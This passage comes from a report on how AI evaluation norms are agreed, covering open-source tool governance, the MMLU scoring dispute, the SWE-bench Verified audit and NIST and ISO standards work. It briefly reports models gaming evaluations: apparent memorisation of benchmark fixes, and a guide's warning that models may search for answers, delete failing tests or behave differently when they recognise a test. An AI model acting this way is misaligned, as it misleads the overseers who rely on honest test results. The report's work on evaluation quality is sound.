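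The work also continued during the appeals, and the group held all three last calls before the IAB's final answer or within days of it. Williams (2026), in *WG Last Call*, argued that opponents could not use the publication stage to reverse the decision to adopt. Pausing the draft would have let one determined objector stop the group, which rough consensus is meant to prevent. But a ruling that the group had never agreed to adopt the draft would have come after more than a year of work on it.

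### A fixed threshold or a named decision-maker

A Delphi panel with a 75% threshold would have avoided some of this argument. The April 2025 tally of 22 to 7 is 76% and would just pass. The 22 to 21 that Lee reports for February 2026 would fail, and so would the chairs' "roughly 7/10" in July. With a 70% threshold, nobody could tell whether July passed, because "roughly 7/10" might mean 68% or 72%. Fixing the panel before the first round also prevents campaigners from recruiting more participants.

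However, a threshold works only with a fixed panel, and choosing the panel is the same kind of judgement as choosing whose messages to count. Organisers at least choose the panel before they know the answers. But with 75% support, the group could ignore Kobeissi's objection without giving a reason, which an IETF chair is not supposed to do.

A maintainer who accepts a change to an open-source project avoids disputes over whether consensus exists by not claiming that everyone agrees. The project's history shows who accepted the change, and people who dislike it can copy the code and develop their own version. An institute that wants regulators to rely on its norm can't so easily avoid claiming consensus, because its authority depends on the claim that evaluators broadly agree.

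### What an AI evaluation body would have to publish

Suppose a group set up by an AI safety institute considers evaluator B's rule of ten attempts at 10 million tokens each. The chair announces rough consensus with support from "roughly 7/10" of experienced evaluators. A regulator who wants to use the rule would need to know whether the rest were developers protecting their scores or engineers who had found that 10 million tokens was too few.

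The chair could answer most such questions by publishing the rule for weighing responses, set before the call opens, and the result with and without the weighting, broken down by type of employer. The rule might count people who have run agent evaluations in the past year, or who joined the list at least a month before the call. If participants dislike a public list that labels some of them inexpert, the chair could tell each person privately how they were classified and publish only the totals.

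The second is a list of objections, with the group's answer to each and whether the objector accepted it. For B's rule, the entry on token limits might cite test runs at a higher limit and the change the group made because of them. Anyone can check that answer by running the same test, which would not be possible with only a headcount.

Appeals would also need a deadline and a reviewer who had not defended the original decision. If an appeal over a token limit took as long as the one over ML-KEM, the limit could be out of date before the ruling. A reviewer who only had to compare the list of objections with the mail could probably answer within weeks.

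Some of the best evidence in AI evaluation is confidential, a difficulty the TLS group mostly did not face. A developer may base its objection to a token limit on tests of an unreleased model, and publishing the details of a dangerous capability could help an attacker. The chair could publish the objection in general terms and ask an independent evaluator to read the evidence and report whether it supports the claim. Outsiders would have to trust the evaluator, but they would at least know who it was and what question it had answered.

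Some objections to a threshold will have no factual answer, as with the risk of using ML-KEM alone. If a participant wants tests that can rule out a 5% success rate and the group settles on 10%, the list should record that the objector wanted less risk and name the official or body that accepted the higher risk.

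## How do open-source projects set norms through code?

Suppose the maintainers of a shared testing tool prefer evaluator B's rule of ten attempts. One of them changes a setting, the next release includes the change, and evaluators who install that release start allowing ten attempts. This can take days because the maintainers skip the question of whether everyone agrees, a question that occupied the TLS chairs for more than a year. As a result, a norm can also spread before anyone has checked it.

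Most projects keep their code on GitHub or a similar site. Anyone can copy the code, edit the copy and submit a pull request asking the project to accept the edits. Automated tests run on the new code, other people comment, and a maintainer merges the change or rejects it. Projects differ mainly in who can merge changes and what happens when those people disagree.

### Who has the last word

In many young projects, the founder makes the decisions. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, had the final say over it until July 2018, when he stepped down after a bitter argument about a small addition to the language. Programmers call someone in this position a "benevolent dictator for life". This arrangement makes decisions quick and consistent, but the project depends on one person's judgement and patience.

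The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts hundreds of projects, gives each project a committee. For routine changes, a developer can use lazy consensus, for example by announcing that they will add a bug fix in three days unless somebody objects. A formal vote on a code change normally stays open for at least 72 hours and needs three votes in favour and none against. A vote against from a committee member is a veto, which nobody can overrule. A veto is valid only if the objector gives a technical reason, such as a security hole or a loss of speed.

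An Apache objector can veto a change and so has more power than an objector at the IETF, where a chair can go ahead once the group has answered the objection. Fewer people have that power, though, since only committee members' votes are binding. The Apache Software Foundation's *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* admits that the veto looks likely to cause gridlock but denies that it does. Two Apache rules make this plausible. Nobody can veto a release, which needs only a majority and at least three votes in favour. People can also cast fractional votes, so a developer who strongly dislikes a change but won't block it can vote −0.9.

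After Van Rossum stepped down, Python's core developers chose among several written proposals for running the project. They adopted *PEP 13* (2018), under which the core team elects a five-member steering council after each feature release. People who want to make a significant change write a Python Enhancement Proposal (PEP) that explains the design and the reasons for it, and the council accepts or rejects the proposal. No more than two council members may work for the same employer, and members with a conflict of interest must abstain. The core team can remove the council by a two-thirds vote.

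Rust, another programming language, divides decisions among specialist teams. Anyone can write a proposal. A member of the language team or one of its advisors then starts the decision through a bot, which posts a checkbox for each team member. Once enough members have ticked their boxes, a final comment period begins, and the decision stands if nobody raises a concern before it ends. This resembles an IETF last call, except that everybody can see whose approval counts and who has given it. A Leadership Council of representatives from the main teams handles matters that cross team boundaries and leaves most decisions to the teams.

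### The right to leave

An open-source licence lets anyone copy a project and develop the copy separately, which programmers call forking. In December 2014, several leading contributors to Node.js, software for running JavaScript on servers, started a fork called io.js because they thought the company in charge was holding the project back. Enough developers followed that the two projects merged in 2015, under a new foundation that gave contributors more control.

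The threat of a fork restrains maintainers only when enough skilled people are ready to leave and users can easily follow them. The number of forks doesn't measure the strength of that threat, because GitHub calls any personal copy a fork, including one made to submit a single correction. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed 286 forks of the UK institute's testing tool, Inspect, in August 2025. Most of them are probably ordinary personal copies.

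Forking is a weaker check on an evaluation norm than on most software. If half of all evaluators moved to a fork that allows ten attempts, both halves would have working tools, but they could no longer compare scores with each other, which was the reason for having a norm. Evaluators who dislike a default can also override it for their own tests, which is easier than forking, so few will fork and the maintainers will hear little from those who disagree.

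### Norms that nobody voted for

A 2023 dispute showed how much a tool's defaults can affect results. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, ran a public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. One of its tests was MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Meta's largest LLaMA model scored about 49% on the leaderboard's MMLU test, although its published score was about 64%.

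The leaderboard used the LM Evaluation Harness, testing software from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares this software with two other programs that run the MMLU test, its creators' original code and Stanford University's HELM testing suite. All three used the same questions and showed the model five worked examples first. The prompts differed only in details, such as whether a line named the subject.

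The programs differed more in how they determined the model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The original code chose whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability. HELM took the most likely of all tokens, so if that was "Zygote", the model got the question wrong even if it ranked the correct letter above the other three. The harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

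| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B by about 8 points under the original code but lost by about 4 points under the harness. The weakest models did little better than random guessing (25%) on the other two programs but scored higher on the harness, so the harness was not simply stricter. Contributors also reported a fault in how the harness split text into tokens for LLaMA models, so the table may overstate the effect of the scoring method.

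Nobody had voted for any of these methods. A programmer had written one into the harness, Hugging Face had built a leaderboard on the harness, and readers took the leaderboard's ranking as the MMLU ranking. The fix was just as informal. A volunteer rewrote the harness's MMLU code to match the original, the maintainers accepted the change, and Hugging Face retested all the models.

That repair restored agreement with published scores but didn't settle which method measures knowledge best. Hugging Face's researchers thought that restricting the model to four letters might help weak models too much. Choosing the original code was still sensible, because most of the benefit came from everyone using the same method. But a year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still described problems that made MMLU scores hard to compare. Stanford responded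 with a new leaderboard that used standardised prompts, and it published every raw prompt and prediction.

### Who can change the shared tools

AISI released Inspect in May 2024, and governments and non-profits now use it for much of their testing. UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation divides an evaluation into a dataset of tasks, a solver that prompts the model or runs it as an agent, and a scorer that grades the result. An evaluator can replace any of these parts and set limits on each task. Anything the evaluator doesn't change stays as the person who wrote the code set it. By default, for instance, Inspect runs each task once, as evaluator A did.

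Inspect has spread because building a testing tool takes a lot of work. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave up its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect, citing features that would have taken months to build. METR built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes code to it. By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect. These are good reasons to choose the tool, but they don't show that its default number of attempts suits every test.

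Anyone can propose a change to Inspect, but everybody installs the version in AISI's repository. In August 2025 Ecosyste.ms listed a permissive licence for the project but no governance document, so contributors could not find out there who would settle a dispute. That is normal for a tool that one organisation wrote for its own use. It is more awkward when other governments rely on it, because they can submit code but have no formal say in what AISI accepts.

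Inspect Evals, a separate project, supplies more than 200 ready-made tests that run on Inspect. Arcadia Impact, a UK non-profit, maintains it under contract to AISI. Volunteers write many of the tests in groups supervised by a technical project manager, and both sides review each other's work. AISI said it hoped the project would ease problems such as the lack of shared measurement standards.

EleutherAI's harness works similarly. Outsiders submit pull requests, and a small group of maintainers decides on them. Its tests now carry version numbers, which contributors should raise when a change affects scores. This kind of review works well for catching programming errors, because a reviewer can run the new code and compare its scores with those in the paper that introduced the benchmark. That comparison would catch a mistake like the one with LLaMA. But if the benchmark itself has faulty tasks,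 a correct implementation will reproduce them.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

Researchers released SWE-bench in 2023, with tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each proposed fix, the grader runs tests that failed on the old code, to check that the bug is gone, and tests that already passed, to check that nothing else broke. The tasks and the grader were public, so any laboratory could run the benchmark without asking permission.

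Many SWE-bench tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers judging each one independently. It published the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on this version as a standard figure when they launched models, although no standards body had taken part.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test, at least six OpenAI engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults. In one, the tests imported a function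 called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Another task described only one of three bugs that the original programmer had fixed together, but its tests checked all three.

Those figures imply that 82 of the 138 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, were faulty. If no model could solve these 82 without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best result at the time.

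GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning mentioned details from the release notes of the software it was repairing. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months, although memory may not explain all of the solutions. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks, and each could reproduce some fixes or descriptions exactly. This is strong evidence that the models had seen parts of the test in training, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

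The audit's engineers looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed, so they were likely to find tests that reject good fixes but miss tests that accept bad ones. In METR's study, maintainers rejected many fixes that had passed the automated tests, which suggests that tests that accept bad fixes are common too.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, 18 months after publishing it, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would track the new benchmark because it gave a clearer signal. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after 19 weeks, on 8 July (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*).

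The second audit was encouragingly fast. An automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents that could run the code then examined those tasks under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken, while human engineers found 249. The reviewers sometimes disagreed about what was wrong, but "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task. OpenAI thinks that better models make such faults much easier to find. If so, an organisation could run this kind of audit before recommending a benchmark, though replacing a worn-out benchmark is a separate problem.

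### A standard that began as code

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how an AI application connects to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database, so a developer can write one connection and use it with many models. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 with free code libraries. By December 2025, the MCP team counted more than 97 million downloads of those libraries a month, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all supported the protocol in their products. Monthly downloads were close to 500 million by July 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. Automated systems download the same library repeatedly, so these figures greatly exceed the number of users, but they leave little doubt that the protocol became the common choice.

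Formal rules came after adoption. In July 2025, eight months after launch, the Model Context Protocol (2025) maintainers announced that processes suited to a small team had reached their limits, and introduced written proposals modelled on those of Python and Rust. Under the Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal now needs a working group to sponsor it and a prototype that reviewers can run. The core maintainers meet every two weeks to accept proposals, reject them or return them with comments. According to one Model Context Protocol record, they adopted a new procedure in late 2025 by eight votes to none, in a poll on the chat service Discord.

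An accepted proposal that changes how the Model Context Protocol behaves also needs a shared test before it becomes final. According to the proposal that introduced this requirement, a single working program proves only that the feature can be built. Programmers working in other programming languages still have to interpret the English text, and tests sometimes revealed that two supposedly compliant libraries disagreed. A file now lists every "must" and "should" in each such proposal, with either the test that checks it or the reason there is no test. If a test contradicts the text, the text prevails. Evaluators could use the same arrangement for a written norm about attempts, since their trouble with MMLU also began with several programs that supposedly ran the same test.

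In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Companies pay to join the fund, which had 305 member organisations by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Its governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while the maintainers keep control of the technical work.

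The transfer changed who owns the project more than who runs it. Under the Model Context Protocol governance document, two lead maintainers can veto any decision. Only they can propose changes to the governance rules, and two thirds of the core maintainers must approve those changes. Both leads work at Anthropic. The second, Den Delimarsky, took up the role in April 2026, when the project also added a core maintainer from Amazon (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Seats belong to individuals, not companies, but unlike Python's rules, the document doesn't limit how many holders may share an employer. It also doesn't give the core maintainers a vote to remove the leads. Rival companies accept this for now, and the open licence would let them leave with the code if they changed their minds.

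Fast changes to the protocol made extra work for developers. The July 2026 release removed sessions, which required a server to remember each user's connection, because they made large services hard to run. Developers whose software relied on sessions had to rewrite it. The maintainers had frozen the text on 21 May and given people ten weeks to try it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) team does not intend breaking changes to become normal, and has promised at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature.

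MCP's maintainers published their standard, revised it and rebuilt its core in about the time the AI Preferences group spent without publishing one. But their task was easier. One company designed MCP before anyone else had a stake in it, and nearly everyone who adopted it gained from using the same protocol. The AI Preferences group had to find agreement between publishers and AI companies, which want opposite things from a preference signal.

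### Paying for a seat

MLCommons sets norms more formally. This consortium of companies, universities and other organisations grew out of MLPerf, a set of tests for comparing how fast different hardware trains and runs AI models. Working groups write the rules. In MLPerf's closed division, every company must use an equivalent model under the same rules, while the open division allows more freedom. Companies review one another's submissions before publication, which gives each a reason to look for its competitors' shortcuts.

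MLCommons also controls the MLPerf name. A company may copy the public code and change the rules, but it may not present the outcome as an official MLPerf result. Readers can therefore tell which results followed the agreed procedure, even when others fork the code. However, companies with a financial stake in the results do much of the rule-writing, and small evaluators have less time and money to take part.

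In December 2024 MLCommons published AILuminate, which grades chatbots' responses to prompts in 12 hazard categories. It keeps many of its prompts private so that developers cannot train on them. SWE-bench Verified was public, so anyone could find its faults, but models could also learn its answers. With a private test, outsiders have to trust that the organisation has looked for faults itself.

### Where the method breaks down

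Power tends to concentrate in a small group as open projects grow, and even a group with no interest in steering the results can run out of money or time. The maintainers of Inspect Evals, whose users include AISI, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked for $50,000 on the funding site Manifund to keep operating while they looked for more varied support. Replacing its 200 tests would cost those users far more. Maintainers also leave. Of the twelve people MCP lists as current or former lead and core maintainers, four have stepped back, including one of its two inventors. MCP has coped because it has rules for appointing successors.

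Changes to a tool can also break comparisons even when they are disclosed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it uses only 484 of the 500 tasks and that in February 2026 it greatly upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. If a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks, or 80%, Epoch AI's figure for the same performance could be anything from 79.3% to 82.6%, depending on how many of the 16 excluded tasks the model solved. A reader who copies that figure into a chart next to a developer's own will probably leave out the explanation.

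Scores can also differ for reasons outside the testing tool. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) described how OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b got different scores on a mathematics test depending on which company hosted it. OpenAI provided a compatibility test that hosts could run, and the scores changed after several hosts fixed their software. A written rule telling hosts to run the model correctly would have done less, because they presumably thought they already were.

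Wide use does not prove that a benchmark is sound. Developers routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores in model launches while about a sixth of its tasks had serious faults. The benchmark's popularity attracted the scrutiny that exposed these faults, but only after developers had relied on the scores for more than a year. Laboratories adopt a benchmark partly because their competitors report it, so each additional user adds little independent evidence of quality, like the later experts in a cascade.

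People who don't program have the least say in open-source projects. MCP's prototype requirement is reasonable for a protocol, but a similar requirement for evaluation norms would have shut out the civil rights groups that commented on NIST's draft guidance. Python's rules are more generous and count documentation, community work and design towards membership of the core team, which elects the council, but they still exclude people who don't contribute to Python. A patient whose hospital uses a poorly tested AI system is unlikely to follow pull requests, and maintainers have no duty to ask for the patient's views.

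### Attempts and budget as default settings

Suppose evaluator B submits a pull request to a shared testing tool to allow ten attempts of 10 million tokens each. Tools such as Inspect can already run a task ten times, but they can combine the ten results in different ways. Averaging them would give about 20% for the agent in the earlier example, while B's way of counting would usually report the task as solved. B therefore needs the maintainers to change two defaults, the number of attempts and the way results are combined. A reviewer who looked only at the number of attempts could miss the change to how results are combined, which matters more.

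Whether the pull request passes depends on the project's decision rule. Under lazy consensus, it could pass in three days because nobody read it. Under Apache's voting rules, one committee member could block it by explaining that it would raise every user's computing bill up to tenfold. A lead maintainer could accept it despite that objection. The maintainers could also avoid the conflict by keeping the old default and adding B's settings as a named option for capability tests, since a customer-facing agent needs a different test.

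If they do change the default, they should give the test a new version number. Otherwise an agent that failed to fix the bug in March might appear to have learned to fix it by April, although only the tool had changed. MCP's scoring of its libraries is a good model. Its maintainers grade libraries against one fixed release of the shared tests, so new tests don't affect grades until the next round.

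Code is particularly good at enforcing reporting requirements. The tool can record the number of attempts, the token limit, the scoring rule and its own version in every results file, so evaluators don't have to remember to. This would help with the omissions that Reuel and colleagues found in almost all published results, provided evaluators publish the file. Evaluator C could still lower the limit to 2 million tokens, but readers would see the lower limit in the file. The tool could also flag every attempt cut off by the limit, so that nobody mistakes it for evidence that the agent lacks the ability.

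The maintainers need experiments to choose the token limit, and a shared tool makes those experiments easy to repeat. B could attach runs at 10, 20 and 50 million tokens to the pull request, and a sceptic could run the same files. If the success rate is still rising at 50 million, the maintainers can reject a limit of 10 million without relying on anyone's seniority.

A default is a poor way to set the success rate that a safety test should be able to rule out, such as 5% or 10%, because a busy evaluator would adopt the maintainers' tolerance for risk without choosing it. The software can require the user to enter a figure before the test starts, then calculate the number of attempts needed and record in the results who chose the figure.

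## How fast have governments and standards bodies agreed on AI evaluation norms?

A maintainer can change a testing tool's default in days, but a regulator usually needs a text that many organisations have accepted before it can hold companies to a test. Governments took a little over a year to agree on general principles for AI evaluation, and less than two years to agree on detailed advice for simple tests. By December 2026, they had agreed on very little about evaluating AI agents, the area where evaluators disagree most.

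### Ten members and eight principles

Nine countries and the EU set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and focused on how to test models. Its members met researchers and companies in San Diego that month, and in February 2026 the members published eight areas of consensus and five open questions.

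The members agreed on clear objectives and openness about methods, and also that evaluators should match their settings to their purpose. A test of what a model can do should try to elicit its best performance, while a test of how it will serve customers should imitate normal use. Even on a small budget, evaluators should check their results, for example by reading transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. They should describe each evaluation separately, estimate the uncertainty and explain the main findings in terms that non-specialists can follow. They should also consider other languages and cultures, because a safeguard may work differently in different places.

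None of these principles contains a number, but they can still be useful because evaluators often ignore undisputed rules, as the audit by Reuel and colleagues showed.

The members had not settled how much detail evaluators should publish when that detail could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability, or how flexible a report template should be. They also disagreed about whether an evaluation needs a risk model, which is an account of how the ability under test could lead to harm. It was also unresolved how to test a whole AI system, such as a chatbot with its filters and tools, and what to do first when money is short.

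By July 2026, individual members had published answers to three of the five questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute advised evaluators with little money to ask first what decision the test will inform, then run light tests and go deeper only if those find something. Canada's institute argued for openness about aims and methods, but would withhold material such as test questions about chemical weapons. Singapore's institute explained how to test whole systems in realistic conditions. An institute can publish sooner when it doesn't need nine others to agree, but its paper doesn't commit the others to its approach.

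### What the first joint guide recommends

In July 2026, the network's members completed their first joint guide, a *Best Practice* document on automated evaluation. It advises tuning prompts on 70–80% of the tasks and is meant for independent evaluators who run existing tests and have a program or a second model grade the answers.

Suppose such an evaluator wants to know whether a model can answer graduate-level chemistry questions. Under the guide, the evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test and defines the ability precisely. The evaluator then surveys public benchmarks, reads some of their questions and looks for signs that a benchmark is saturated or that the model was trained on it.

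The evaluator then splits the questions into three non-overlapping sets: two to five questions for informal experiments, most of the rest for tuning, and the last 20–30% kept unseen until the final run. The evaluator starts with small trial runs to catch bugs and keeps complete logs of every run, including the model version, the company hosting the model and all settings.

The guide also lists problems that an average score can hide. A model may search for the answers online, delete the tests it fails, or behave differently when it recognises a test. A hosting company may run a degraded copy of the model, so the guide suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores.

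Holding back questions for the reported score makes that score less precise. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, reserving 20% leaves 100 tasks for the reported score. If a model has a 60% chance on each task, the standard error of that score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points, against 2.2 points for all 500. Two equally good models would then score more than about 14 points apart in one of every 20 comparisons. According to a footnote in the guide, the number of tasks matters more than the percentage, so evaluators with a very large benchmark can tune on a smaller share, while those with a small one must choose between a biased score and an imprecise one.

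The guide is less specific about how to count attempts. It recommends several trials per question, as many as the budget allows, and leaves evaluators to choose how to combine the results. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly on each of five trials, an evaluator who accepts any success will report the question as solved 67% of the time, while one who requires at least three correct answers will do so 6% of the time. Both comply with the guide if they explain their choice and document the method.

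The document also leaves open whether a cheaper version of an evaluation, using less computing, counts as good practice. This matters most to the small evaluators the document is meant to help.

### Sensible staging or the easy part first?

The guide excludes several kinds of test that governments care about:

- agentic evaluations, such as the bug-fixing task that divided evaluators A, B and C;
- red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards;
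- propensity evaluations, which measure how a model tends to behave;
- human uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's performance compared with, for example, an internet search.

It also leaves out how to build a test and how to interpret the results.

It makes sense to start with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first, much of the advice also applies to agents, and the guide refers readers to other sources for the rest, including a protocol from METR. If the ten members had waited until they agreed about agents, they might have published nothing in 2026.

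But regulators most need an agreed method for the omitted subjects. A multiple-choice chemistry test shows what a model knows, but an official needs an uplift study to find out whether the model would help an amateur make a weapon. AISI found that a larger token limit revealed abilities in agentic cybersecurity tasks that a smaller limit had hidden. The guide mentions this problem briefly, describes it as more relevant to agents and links to AISI's article.

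Starting with the least contested part is sensible only if the harder parts follow soon. UK AISI says the members will next focus particularly on agentic capabilities, but gives no date. The first guide took about seven months from the San Diego meeting, so a second at the same pace would appear in early 2027. It may well take longer, because the first guide built on a NIST draft and this time the members will have to discuss attempts and budgets.

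### NIST's draft and what its critics wanted

NIST released that draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. When the network published its principles two weeks later, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said the consensus reflected much of the work of NIST's own AI centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

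Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who study AI agents, objects that the draft concentrates on how often a model succeeds and neglects how reliably it does so. Two agents can both score 70% on a benchmark of 100 tasks, one by always solving the same 70 and the other by having a 70% chance of solving each task on any run. The first agent's owner can give the remaining 30 tasks to people. The second agent can be expected to solve only about 17 of the tasks in all five of five runs, since 0.7^5 is about 0.17.

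The researchers based their comment on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They measured whether agents gave consistent results, coped with rephrased instructions, recognised when they were likely to fail, and avoided serious harm when they failed. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks, and newer models may do better. Their main request is that NIST treat reliability as a theme throughout the document rather than an optional extra. Among other changes, they want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they use five runs per task.

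The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* came from 18 civil rights and civil society groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance. The alliance had tested whether language models recommended different homes to buyers of different races. It concluded that the most consequential decision comes at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure, since a well-run accuracy test can miss discrimination entirely.

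The groups asked NIST to recommend two checks for AI used in fields such as housing, lending and employment. The first tests whether the system responds differently to otherwise identical requests from people in different protected groups. The second tests whether one group has worse outcomes even when the system applies the same rule to everyone. They also wanted human review and tests in real use, because the alliance's staff had found invented answers and faulty prompts that the automated scoring missed.

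NIST could accept the Princeton proposal largely on technical grounds, although five runs cost about five times as much as one. The civil rights proposal requires value judgments about which uses are serious enough to need the extra tests and how large a difference between groups is acceptable. The network's guide adopts neither proposal in full. It recommends repeated trials but gives no advice on testing for discrimination, and it discusses a hiring tool only in terms of the trade-off between missing good candidates and accepting weak ones.

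NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-2 by early December, eight months after comments closed. The network's guide still relies on the draft throughout, so evaluators in other countries may be following advice that NIST has yet to revise in response to its critics.

Outsiders can also see little of how NIST deals with the objections. NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments it received, but warned that they might become public. These two are available because their senders posted them. The IETF, by contrast, keeps its objections in a public archive. Another part of the US government has been more secretive. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration withheld key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

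NIST has kept producing drafts. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft of a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own tests. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft glossary and classification of attacks on AI systems, intended to establish a common language. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed on 24 November. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that NIST now uses in place of "AI" in new documents. The uplift draft covers one of the subjects that the network left out. It is open for comment until 22 February 2027, so a final version is unlikely before spring.

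### Drafting before the formal process begins

In March 2025 NIST started a pilot project to speed up formal standards. People had told it that AI standards must come quickly and also draw on a wider range of people than usual, which are difficult to achieve together. In the pilot, NIST writes a "zero draft" with public input, then offers it to a standards body as a starting point.

For each subject, NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it. The standards body then begins its own process and may change anything in the draft. This should save time at the start because the committee already has a text to work from. It also lets people comment by email without joining a committee, which can take years of meetings and travel. However, committee members who were not part of the earlier discussion may repeat arguments that NIST thought it had settled.

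NIST chose two subjects. One is public documentation of models and datasets, including a list of details that developers should or could disclose, and the other is testing of AI systems. NIST published the documentation draft in July 2026, 16 months after the project began, with comments open until 16 September. The testing draft was still an outline at the end of July, and NIST plans to keep it to a general framework without specific test methods.

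A project meant to speed up standards took longer to produce its first full draft than the network took to publish its principles. The comparison is a little unfair, since a draft standard needs more detail than a list of principles. But even a finished zero draft is only a proposal that still has to go through the formal process.

### How ISO and the European committee agree

ISO and its electrotechnical partner, the IEC, write AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42. Their definition of consensus, which resembles the IETF's, requires that no important group sustain its opposition on important issues, but it doesn't require unanimity. Experts draft the text in working groups, and countries then vote on it through their national standards bodies.

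Under ISO's rules, a draft needs the support of two thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If 30 countries vote, all of them participating members, with 21 in favour and nine against, the draft fails because 30% opposed it, even though 70% supported it. Each country has one vote, however many experts it has, so a company cannot win by sending more employees to take part, but it can still try to influence several national bodies.

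The main vote lasts 12 weeks, and a final vote, if the committee needs one, lasts another eight. Voting alone can therefore take almost five months, on top of drafting, translation and replies to comments.

ISO and the IEC are developing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. Part 8 covers benchmarks and red-teaming for language models, including one subject that the network's guide omits. The editor of Part 8 is James Gealy of the French non-profit SaferAI. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) also lists him as leader of an early project on the safety of AI models and as co-editor of the European standard on AI risk management. Having the same person work on several texts can help keep them consistent, but it also suggests that few people have both the knowledge and the time for this work.

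The European standard comes from JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. National standards bodies in the EU and several neighbouring countries vote and send experts, many of whom work for companies or consultancies. Groups representing consumers, workers and small businesses can take part but not vote.

JTC 21's work has legal consequences that the network's guide lacks. If the European Commission accepts a JTC 21 standard under the AI Act, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. These requirements include accuracy, robustness and risk management in high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For the most advanced general-purpose models, the EU has meanwhile relied on a code of practice published in July 2025.

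The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted two emergency measures. They allowed a draft that passes its first public vote to be published without the usual final vote, and they assigned a small group of experts to finish the most delayed drafts.

Critics could say these measures save time by removing opportunities to object, but the drafts still go back to the working groups, and every country can comment before the first vote. Skipping the final vote seems reasonable when the first one shows broad support and the text has changed little. Relying on a small drafting group is riskier, because other members may feel they don't have time to reopen its choices.

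In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, partly because the standards were not ready. As of May 2026, three years after the request, Gealy was still co-editing the risk management standard.

| Project | Start | First substantial text | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's principles | November 2024 | February 2026 | Five questions left open |
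| Network's guide | December 2025 | July 2026 | Agents to follow, no date |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Not announced | January 2026 (draft) | No final version apparent by December 2026 |
| Zero draft on documentation | March 2025 | July 2026 (draft) | Comments closed in September 2026 |
| Zero draft on testing | March 2025 | None by July 2026 | Outline only |
| NIST uplift guidance | Not announced | November 2026 (draft) | Comments open until February 2027 |
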